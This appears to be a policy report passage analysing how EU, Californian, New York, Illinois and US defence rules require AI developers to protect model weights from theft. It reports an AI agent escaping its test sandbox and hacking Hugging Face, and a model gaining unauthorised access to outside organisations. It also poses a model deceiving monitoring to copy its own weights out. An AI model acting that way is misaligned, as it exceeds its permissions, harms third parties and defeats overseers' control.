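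If so, the AI Office may hold every developer of a model with systemic risk to roughly the OC3 standard, but its case against a company that had not signed the code would be weaker. Such a company could argue that adequate protection means something less than stopping ten professionals with €1 million, and the AI Office would have to show why the definition in a voluntary code should determine what counts as adequate. A signatory has already accepted the definition and set out its Security Goal in writing, so an investigator could compare its defences with that goal.

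### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and information (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model (Article 92) and require measures from the company (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

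These powers suit some of the duties in Article 55 better than others. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can evaluate a model through a software interface or other technical means, including its source code. Evaluators can learn a lot this way about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but little about whether a spy could enter the server room. To assess security, the Commission will probably rely heavily on documents supplied by the company. It can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

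Forced withdrawal from the market is the closest European equivalent to revoking a nuclear licence. The threat of losing many customers might persuade a developer to improve its defences, but unlike a reactor's owner, the developer could continue training and storing models elsewhere.

The Act's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date, although its timetable has changed in other respects since 2024. Some users of high-risk AI systems must assess effects on fundamental rights, and according to Uuk this requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

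### Models that a company has not released

Whether Article 55 covers a model before its release is disputed. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a republished legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, a company would have no duty under the Act to secure a model it was still testing or had decided to keep for its own use. A thief might well prefer such a model, because it could be more capable than any on the market.

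The Code's signatories have promised more than this, because its commitment covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. The commitment cites Article 55 and two of the Act's recitals as its basis, so the drafters evidently thought the legal duty also applied before release. It would also make little sense for the law to protect weights only after release, since a spy could copy them earlier. But if a court preferred the narrower definition, the protection of unreleased models would depend on a voluntary promise.

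### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions on Article 55. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers received requests, but that the Commission did not publish the full list.

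OpenAI and Anthropic then received further requests about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own, had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the requests on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

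*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed over whether the Act covered the incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the Union, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

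The incidents involved models breaking into other organisations, whereas the Security Goal is mainly about people breaking into the developer. An investigation might therefore focus on the duties to reduce risks and report incidents, without determining whether either company could stop an OC3 gang. It could still produce evidence about the protection of weights, because the sandboxes meant to contain an agent during a test are also one of the Code's defences against a model that tries to copy itself.

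## State laws in California, New York and Illinois since September 2025

California, New York and Illinois require developers to tell the public how they protect their model weights. The developers need not name any attacker, whereas signatories of the European Code tell a regulator which attackers they intend to withstand. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

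The three laws share most of their wording. Their main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that has raised billions from investors but has not yet sold anything is exempt from those duties, although its weights may be just as valuable to a thief.

### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

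The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which states how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. The seventh is securing unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

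California's law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. The attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no level of security, but a developer that publishes a level must meet it. If a company promised SL3 and did not provide it, the attorney general would only have to prove that the company had not done what it promised. Under SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, a fine would also have required harm, theft or an imminent threat.

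The attorney general could also sue over what the company says about its security. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so a company that honestly but wrongly believed its defences met its promise could still have broken the law.

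Detecting a broken promise is harder, because SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect a developer. The attorney general would depend mainly on employees, journalists and visible break-ins. The Act protects employees who report a violation if they are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents, which probably includes many security engineers. It does not protect contractors, because the legislature removed them from the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This gap is significant because companies in this field often hire outside testers and guards.

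The Act also doesn't define "unreleased", which leaves room for dispute. The word could mean any weights the company has not published, or only the weights of models not yet on sale. The Act elsewhere requires developers to state a model's "release date", which suggests that a model counts as released once customers can use it. On that reading, the framework would not have to cover the weights of a company's best-selling model, even though they are still secret. The broader reading makes more sense because the clause is about weights, not models, but a developer could defend the narrower one. The clause doesn't cover algorithmic insights on either reading.

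### Which promises a state could enforce

The mechanism's effectiveness depends on what the developer writes. The committee's analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. The table gives five hypothetical promises that a developer could plausibly publish under the Act.

| Hypothetical promise | What the attorney general would have to prove | Main difficulty |
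|---|---|---|
| To withstand OC3 attackers | That ten professionals with several months and $1 million would probably succeed | Proof needs an attack test or expert witnesses, who may disagree |
| To adopt every measure in the SL3 benchmark | That at least one measure is missing | A company can adopt the whole list and still have a gap |
| To withstand criminals and insiders, but not state services | That the defences would fail against someone other than a state | After a theft, the company can blame a state |
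| To aim for SL4 by 2028 | That the company was not really trying | An aim is not a promise of a result |
| To take measures appropriate to the risk | That the measures were clearly inappropriate | The company decides what is appropriate |

Security reviews reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (SL3). A review that placed a company just below SL3 would be evidence of a violation if the company's framework promised SL3, but would be of little use if the framework promised only appropriate measures. In either case, the attorney general would have to obtain the review itself, because a newspaper's account would not be enough in court.

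The third promise, which leaves out state attackers, would be lawful because no U.S. state requires developers to defend against them. It would also be more honest than a vague promise from a company that could not stop a foreign intelligence service. Customers and officials would at least know that nobody had promised to stop one.

SB 53 also allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, so a developer's framework could promise basic protection for most models and stronger protection once the developer's own tests show that a model is dangerous. The attorney general might then have to challenge the tests before arguing that the model's security was inadequate.

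A developer can also weaken its security commitments later without anyone's approval. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that expected to miss SL4 could therefore lower its target to SL3 beforehand, as long as it publicly explained why.

The Act does give outside standards one way to influence these documents, because the first of the ten topics is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most leading companies adopted the SL5 Task Force's draft, for example, every large developer would have to describe its approach to the draft, though it could still decline to follow it.

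Similarly, if a signatory of the EU's Code copied its Security Goal into its Californian framework, a California court could enforce a duty to withstand roughly an OC3 attacker. The company has little reason to do this voluntarily, because it can describe its practices in that framework without stating the goal.

### Redactions and thefts that nobody has to report

A developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

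Security measures are the easiest part of a framework to justify removing, since attackers could use the details to get around them. Naming an attacker class reveals much less. A company might still argue that admitting it cannot stop an OC4 operation would invite one, but the agencies that run such operations can probably work out that weakness without the admission.

Nuclear regulation also keeps details secret, but the regulator writes the secret description of the attacker and reads the plant's security plan. Under California's SB 53, the developer writes the redacted parts of its framework, and the law does not expressly entitle any official to read them. The attorney general would presumably have to demand them during an investigation or lawsuit. The developer must comply with the whole framework, so a redacted promise is probably as binding as a public one, but outsiders are unlikely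 to notice if the developer breaks it.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. As Hochul first signed it, the Act required developers to make unredacted documents available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended Act has California's rule that developers keep the full text for five years.

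The reporting rules leave a larger gap. All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and used them quietly, the theft would cause no such injury, at least at first, and the developer would not have to tell the state. These laws are therefore least likely to reveal the kind of theft that the upper security levels are meant to prevent.

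Earlier versions of the bills defined incidents more broadly. An early text of the RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, counted the theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In California, the committee records that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Some limit is defensible, because "unauthorized access" could otherwise include trivial mistakes by employees. But a limit to confirmed copying of the weights would have solved that problem without requiring harm.

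The definition also sets a higher bar for reporting theft by humans than for reporting deception by AI models. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. If a model tricked the monitoring system and copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer might well have to report it. If a spy did the same thing, the developer would have to report it only if it caused an injury.

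Signatories of the EU's Code must already report thefts to the AI Office even if nobody is hurt, so sending the same report to an American state would take them little extra work. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so fear of publicity is a weak reason to keep thefts from officials.

### New York's wording, rules and registration

New York's legislature at first wanted to require more than disclosure of a company's existing practices. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, also on the New York State Senate's website, required developers to describe "reasonable" cybersecurity protections to reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". This requirement resembled the clause in SB 1047. When Hochul signed the Act, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature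 to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely and no longer mentions sophisticated actors in its clause on weights. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California requires one that describes how the developer "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two frameworks identical, but the difference in wording is useful. A single sentence about appropriate measures might satisfy California, but it would be hard to defend as the detailed description New York requires.

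New York's Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes has been prominent in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The department may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed", a general power that California did not give the agency in charge of its law. The department could probably use this power to define "in detail", for instance by requiring every framework to name the attacker class that the company's defences should stop. A rule setting a minimum class would be harder to justify, because the Act as a whole requires disclosure and lets the developer choose the level of protection.

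A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its offices, certain owners and people officials can contact. The developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the costs of the office known as DIGIT. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), DIGIT opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

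Illinois has a similar rule, with annual renewal. This resembles a licence in form because a company may not operate in the state without a current statement on file. But the statement contains nothing about security, and the Illinois Act gives officials no power to reject it because the company's defences are weak. Through registration, a state learns whom to contact and whom to charge. Registration could become more useful if a legislature added security conditions, because the state would already have a list of the companies and a rule against operating without a valid statement.

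New York is still building the staff to enforce its RAISE Act. The oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither announcement suggests that New York could soon judge for itself whether a developer can stop an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

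| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 |
| Description of weight security | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it | How the developer "approaches" it |
| Report of a theft that causes death or injury | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
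| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |

### What the Illinois audits will check

California and New York considered compulsory audits but dropped them. Illinois kept them in its Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that the Act may mark a new phase of AI regulation, in which third parties verify what companies disclose.

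Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The Section mainly requires developers to publish a framework that covers the ten topics and then to follow it. The Act names no security standard for the auditor to apply and requires no simulated attack. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

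The audit tests security only against what the developer promised in its framework. If the developer promised that two people will approve every access to its weights, the auditor can examine the access records. If it promised an annual attack test by an outside team, the auditor can check that the test happened and perhaps how the developer responded to the results. If it promised to withstand an OC3 attacker, the auditor would have to judge whether it can, and might need to commission its own test. A developer that promised only appropriate measures could pass even if a skilled intruder could get through its defences.

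The auditor has better access than either of the other two states provides. A developer must supply all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted framework, but may require auditors to read them on its premises without taking notes or removing copies. These restrictions are sensible for documents that would help a thief, but they make it harder for an auditor to support a critical finding later.

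State officials learn less about a developer's security than the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act allows the redactions even if the officials ask to see the report.

Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as financial auditors do. The Act also requires experience with people who have technical expertise in "the safety of frontier models", but does not mention expertise in stopping spies. An expert in testing whether a model would help to build a weapon may know little about guarding a data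 centre.

Even so, the audits should improve on relying on employees to report broken promises. An auditor can easily find a missing access log or a cancelled attack test that an outsider would struggle to discover. An auditor's signed finding of a material departure would also give the attorney general strong evidence for a lawsuit.

### The incentive to promise little

A weakness of these laws is that they reward vague promises. A developer that names a security level takes on a legal risk that less specific competitors avoid, and an audit increases that risk by making a failure easier to find. A cautious company lawyer would advise replacing "we will" with "we aim to", and "SL3" with "strong protections". If enough companies took that advice, the public could end up with less precise information than it had when the promises were voluntary.

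California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave information that was "consistent and sufficient". A legal duty at least requires companies to publish something. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company to describe weak defences as "strong". And because a developer has to publish and justify any material change to its framework, journalists and competitors can see when it retreats from an earlier promise.

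These points only partly answer the complaint. They should raise standards at the least open companies, but they don't give the most careful company a reason to promise more. Customers might, especially banks and government departments that want to know whether their supplier is vulnerable to theft. But those customers could get the same assurance through a private contract, without the supplier publishing anything that the attorney general could enforce.

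A fairly small amendment, requiring every framework to state which attacker class each group of models can withstand and how the company knows, would remove much of the advantage of being vague. Developers would have to give an answer, even if it was only "OC2". The answers would be comparable, and the states would not have to decide what level was adequate. The amendment would also make more information public than the European Code does, since much of what signatories tell the AI Office about their Security Goals remains unpublished.

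At the end of October 2026, New York Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill that would make a larger change. The bill, which StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes, would have independent examiners licensed by the state evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told StateScoop that much of what regulators now know comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who risk their careers. He argued that examiners with enough expertise could assess companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them".

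The bill would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including companies with no revenue. It would also let DIGIT limit the computing power a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

A limit on computing power would be closer to suspending a nuclear licence than anything in the three existing laws, because a developer could not pay a fine and keep training. New York's ability to use it against a company with weak defences would depend on how closely theft of the company's model was tied to catastrophic risk. The current RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk to include risk from the "storage" of a model, so officials could argue that a poorly guarded model that can help build biological weapons already poses such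 a risk. The argument would be much weaker for a model whose theft would mainly save a foreign competitor money.

### Executive Order 14365 and the challenge to state laws

The federal government may try to overturn these laws before they have much effect. In December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in April 2026 that the Californian and New York laws "could be prime targets". The firm added that the administration's later policy framework calls for federal law to override state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development.

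An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal lawyers would have to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute overrides it, and no federal statute yet sets security duties for AI developers. They could argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce, since a developer cannot realistically keep one framework for California and another for Texas. They could also argue that forcing a company to publish statements about the dangers of its own products violates its right to free speech.

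The state laws are easier to defend against the argument about commerce because they leave the level of security to the developers. A company that may write its own framework, set its own level of security and redact the sensitive parts will struggle to show a heavy burden. A state law that required SL4, which would mean new buildings and slower research, would be much easier to attack on that ground. The argument about free speech is a greater risk for the current laws than for a plain duty to guard the weights, because it is aimed at disclosure itself and would not apply to such a duty.

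By mid-November 2026, New York had opened its registration website and announced its enforcement unit despite the order. The uncertainty may still affect compliance, because a developer that expects a court or Congress to remove the state laws has less reason to spend money on meeting them. The Illinois audits leave the most time for such a removal, since they begin only in 2028.

Officials in California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's incident reports. Illinois can treat compliance with a suitable federal regime as compliance with its whole Act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. Since federal rules are judged on their requirements for risk assessments and incident reports, a federal law could qualify without regulating how developers protect their weights.

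SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A contract that required stronger security would not conflict, because the developer could comply with both. But a contract that barred the developer from disclosing how it secures a model for military use could override the duty to publish. The public framework would then not describe how the developer protects some of its most sensitive weights.

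## Defence contracts since December 2025

The US government also buys AI, and as a customer it can ask for security that no statute requires. In 2025 the defence department agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). In Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, Congress ordered the department to put security requirements into its AI contracts. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025.

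### The text of Section 1513

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the secretary of defence to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, compromised supply chains, poisoned training data and the theft of AI systems. Protection must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk that theft or tampering would pose, so a frontier model would need far more protection than a program that sorts invoices.

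A paragraph headed "Addressing extreme security risks" adds that the framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which may be "of highest interest to cyber threat actors". Officials are to identify these systems from risk assessments and threat reporting. The framework must also impose requirements on contractors that are designed to mitigate the risks from those attackers. The strictest of these must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", meaning the government's own systems for work such as intelligence, military command and handling secrets.

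Section 1513 comes closer than any other enacted American text to a requirement that AI developers withstand a defined class of attacker. Unlike the state laws and the diffusion rule, it has officials base the defences on what they know about the attackers, much as the NRC does with its design basis threat. The department could raise the requirements as the threat reporting changed, without going back to Congress.

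But the section describes the attacker only vaguely. The paragraph's subheading refers to "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but in the sentence beneath it "highly capable" describes the AI systems, and the attackers are just "cyber threat actors". Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the section doesn't specify the attackers' team size, budget or time limit. Congress presumably meant foreign intelligence services, because a defence modelled on national security systems would be excessive against anyone else.

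That benchmark is also loose. National security systems range from weapons electronics to networks for the most sensitive intelligence, and their protection varies accordingly. RAND's SL5 is at the upper end of the range. The department could set its top tier well below SL5 and still say it had followed the statute. A contractor that adopted every requirement would comply even if a spy then copied the weights, because the requirements need only be "designed to mitigate" the risk.

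Section 1513 is stronger on what a contractor must protect. It covers the acquired system and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, training data and details of the methods and algorithms. This brings algorithmic insights, which the state laws and the European Code's detailed measures leave out, under an enacted security provision.

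None of this binds companies yet. The secretary must first amend the department's procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework. The framework would then bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under a contract or other agreement with the defence department.

### The clauses on tailoring and cost

Congress attached conditions that could weaken the requirements. The requirements must be "narrowly tailored", as far as practicable, to the particular technology a contractor handles and what the contractor does with it. This is reasonable for a cloud company that only hosts a finished model and does not need rules about training. But a developer could use it to argue against measures that work only if they cover the whole company, such as vetting every researcher or isolating the research network. RAND warns that strong defences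 in one place do not make up for a gap in another, which supports broad requirements.

The secretary must also weigh the reduction in security risks against the slowdown in AI development. Higher security levels slow research because isolated networks are harder to work on and engineers open fewer files when they need a colleague's approval. An official could cite this clause to justify a weak top tier, but another could reply that a stolen model speeds up a rival and that the section lists "technological leadership" among the things to consider. The section doesn't specify how much weight each consideration gets.

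Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the department to favour speed, citing a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, is more hopeful about security, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. Both readings are plausible, because imperfect alignment concerns how a model behaves, and an official can tolerate it while still worrying about spies.

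Another clause calls for the department, where feasible, to design the extra requirements for all its software, with special components for highly capable AI. Some of the most useful protections for weights are specific to such AI. For example, a cap on how fast data can leave a building works because weights are very large files, and it would do little for an ordinary program that fits on a memory stick.

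*CMMC for AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The framework must contain its own timetable. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the secretary's progress report to Congress was due.

### How CMMC works and how long it took

The framework must extend the department's existing cybersecurity schemes as far as feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the section names. CMMC has three levels, and a contract specifies which one the supplier needs.

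| Level | Information at stake | Who assesses the contractor | Position since 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about federal contracts | The contractor itself | In force |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret | The contractor itself or an accredited private assessor | Self-assessment in force; private assessment suspended |
| 3 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection | Government assessors | Suspended |

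A contractor at level 2 follows NIST SP 800-171, a government list of security requirements for sensitive information on private networks. The contractor posts its score in a government database and affirms every year that it still complies. A false affirmation can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. According to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, the contractor must also make sure that subcontractors comply before giving them work.

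CMMC is an awkward base for Section 1513 because it checks a list of measures without testing whether they would stop a particular attacker. It is also designed to protect government information held by contractors. The weights of a commercial model belong to the developer and normally contain no defence department documents, so a company could get a certificate for only the part of its network that stores those documents and leave its training cluster outside the assessment. To follow Section 1513, the department would have to widen the scheme to cover the product itself.

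CMMC took almost six years to reach its first phase, in which contractors assessed themselves. It began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. The department completed the main rule in October 2024 and planned to start using it in September 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. At that pace, the requirements under Section 1513 would begin in late 2031, two or three years after the date by which the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to adopt SL5.

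The department could move faster on an AI framework than it did with CMMC. CMMC applies to the whole defence industry, including small machine shops, and much of the resistance to it came from the cost to such firms. The top tier of an AI framework might affect a dozen companies, all with large security teams. The department could write that tier first and negotiate it with each company.

### Progress since the June 2026 deadline

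The secretary's progress report was for the congressional defence committees, and the statute did not require the department to publish it. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that summer, noted that the deadline had passed and that it was still unclear what the framework would do. In July, Basumallik and colleagues listed the framework as something to watch for. The department does not appear to have published the framework since, so developers still cannot look up what the top tier will require.

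A neighbouring provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), set firmer dates. It gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses, and required a report to Congress on its practices by 31 August. The policy must address "model extraction", among other attacks. But Section 1512 governs the department's own conduct and places no duty on developers. For developers, the most useful result may be the part of the August report that had to identify any further legal powers the department needs.

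On 13 July, four weeks after the progress report was due, the department instead suspended the second phase of CMMC. From 10 November, that phase would have required contractors with controlled unclassified information to pass a private assessor's inspection. The suspension also stopped the government-led assessments at level 3. Officials had to remove both requirements from existing and new contracts, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026).

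The stated reason for the suspension was that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the number of defence suppliers quickly (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements*, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested many businesses would leave the industry, and gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small firms' compliance costs. A July 2026 contracting memo from the Department of War (the defence department's other name since September 2025) still requires suppliers to follow NIST SP 800-171 and lets buyers ask for self-assessments at CMMC levels 1 and 2.

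A task force then reviewed the scheme. By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors had an interest in supporting a pause. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the scheme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

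In January *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, said that the department was unlikely to abandon CMMC and would extend it to AI. That may still happen, but for now CMMC, which was supposed to supply inspectors for Section 1513, relies mainly on companies assessing themselves, with some government evaluations. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a more dynamic scheme that depends less on assessments at a single point in time. This would suit AI developers, whose staff, models and access lists change every few weeks, but only if someone outside the company sees the results.

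### National Security Agency guidance on theft by states

Section 6601 of the same act is more specific about the attacker than Section 1513. It directs the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by "nation-state adversaries", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In RAND's terms, these are OC4 and OC5 attackers. The NSA is well placed to write this guidance because it runs such operations against other countries and knows what stops them.

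The assignment closely resembles a Senate bill by Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*, the bill would have had the agency interview experts, visit facilities and recommend protections for weights and model architectures. It covered models whose theft could severely harm national security, such as those that match human experts in cyber operations or in work on biological weapons. It also called for two reports to Congress, each with a public version. The enacted section may not have kept all of these provisions.

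The NSA's guidance does not itself bind developers, but Section 1513 could give it legal force. If the department wrote the guidance into its framework and then into contracts, suppliers of the most capable models would have a binding duty to adopt defences designed against foreign intelligence services. Judging by the text and the summary, neither section requires the department to do this or prevents it from doing so. Section 1513 already directs the secretary to draw on existing reference documents.

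### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump set further terms on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year.

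Lawyers and policy analysts read the termination clause as a response to suppliers that limit how the government uses their models. It could in theory apply to weak security too, because one of the policies calls for rigorous measures to protect the confidentiality of AI systems. But an agency would have to show a pattern of repeated conduct, and one theft is enough for an attacker to obtain the weights.

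The clause on control could affect security indirectly, because the surest way to stop a supplier from switching off a model is to keep a copy on government machines. That copy would give attackers another target, although a classified network is probably better defended than the developer's.

On theft, the memorandum offers companies help instead of imposing terms. Defence, energy and intelligence officials had 120 days (until 3 October) to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The government may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, attack the companies' systems in joint exercises and help strengthen their data centres. RAND thought in 2024 that developers could not reach SL5 without this sort of help. The government could have made the help conditional, for example on companies agreeing to meet a stated security level, but the memorandum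 does not do so.

The memorandum also gave officials until the same date to draft baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies. These practices could become the first half of a standard for suppliers. The draft goes to the White House for review before publication, so officials could have met the deadline without the public seeing the draft. A separate annex to the memorandum is classified.

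### Bills on AI contractors' reports

Several proposals in Congress would make large suppliers tell the department how well they protect their models. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to the weights, and any unauthorised access, theft or sabotage. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

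The bill would require a company to report the theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a material vulnerability within seven days of finding that it is material. Unlike the state laws, it would require a report even if the theft had injured no one, so the department could learn that a spy had copied the weights, provided the company detected it.

Gillibrand had proposed similar deadlines in June in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), a broader bill on the department's use of AI. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, that bill would have required contractors to say whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights. The House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 also contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

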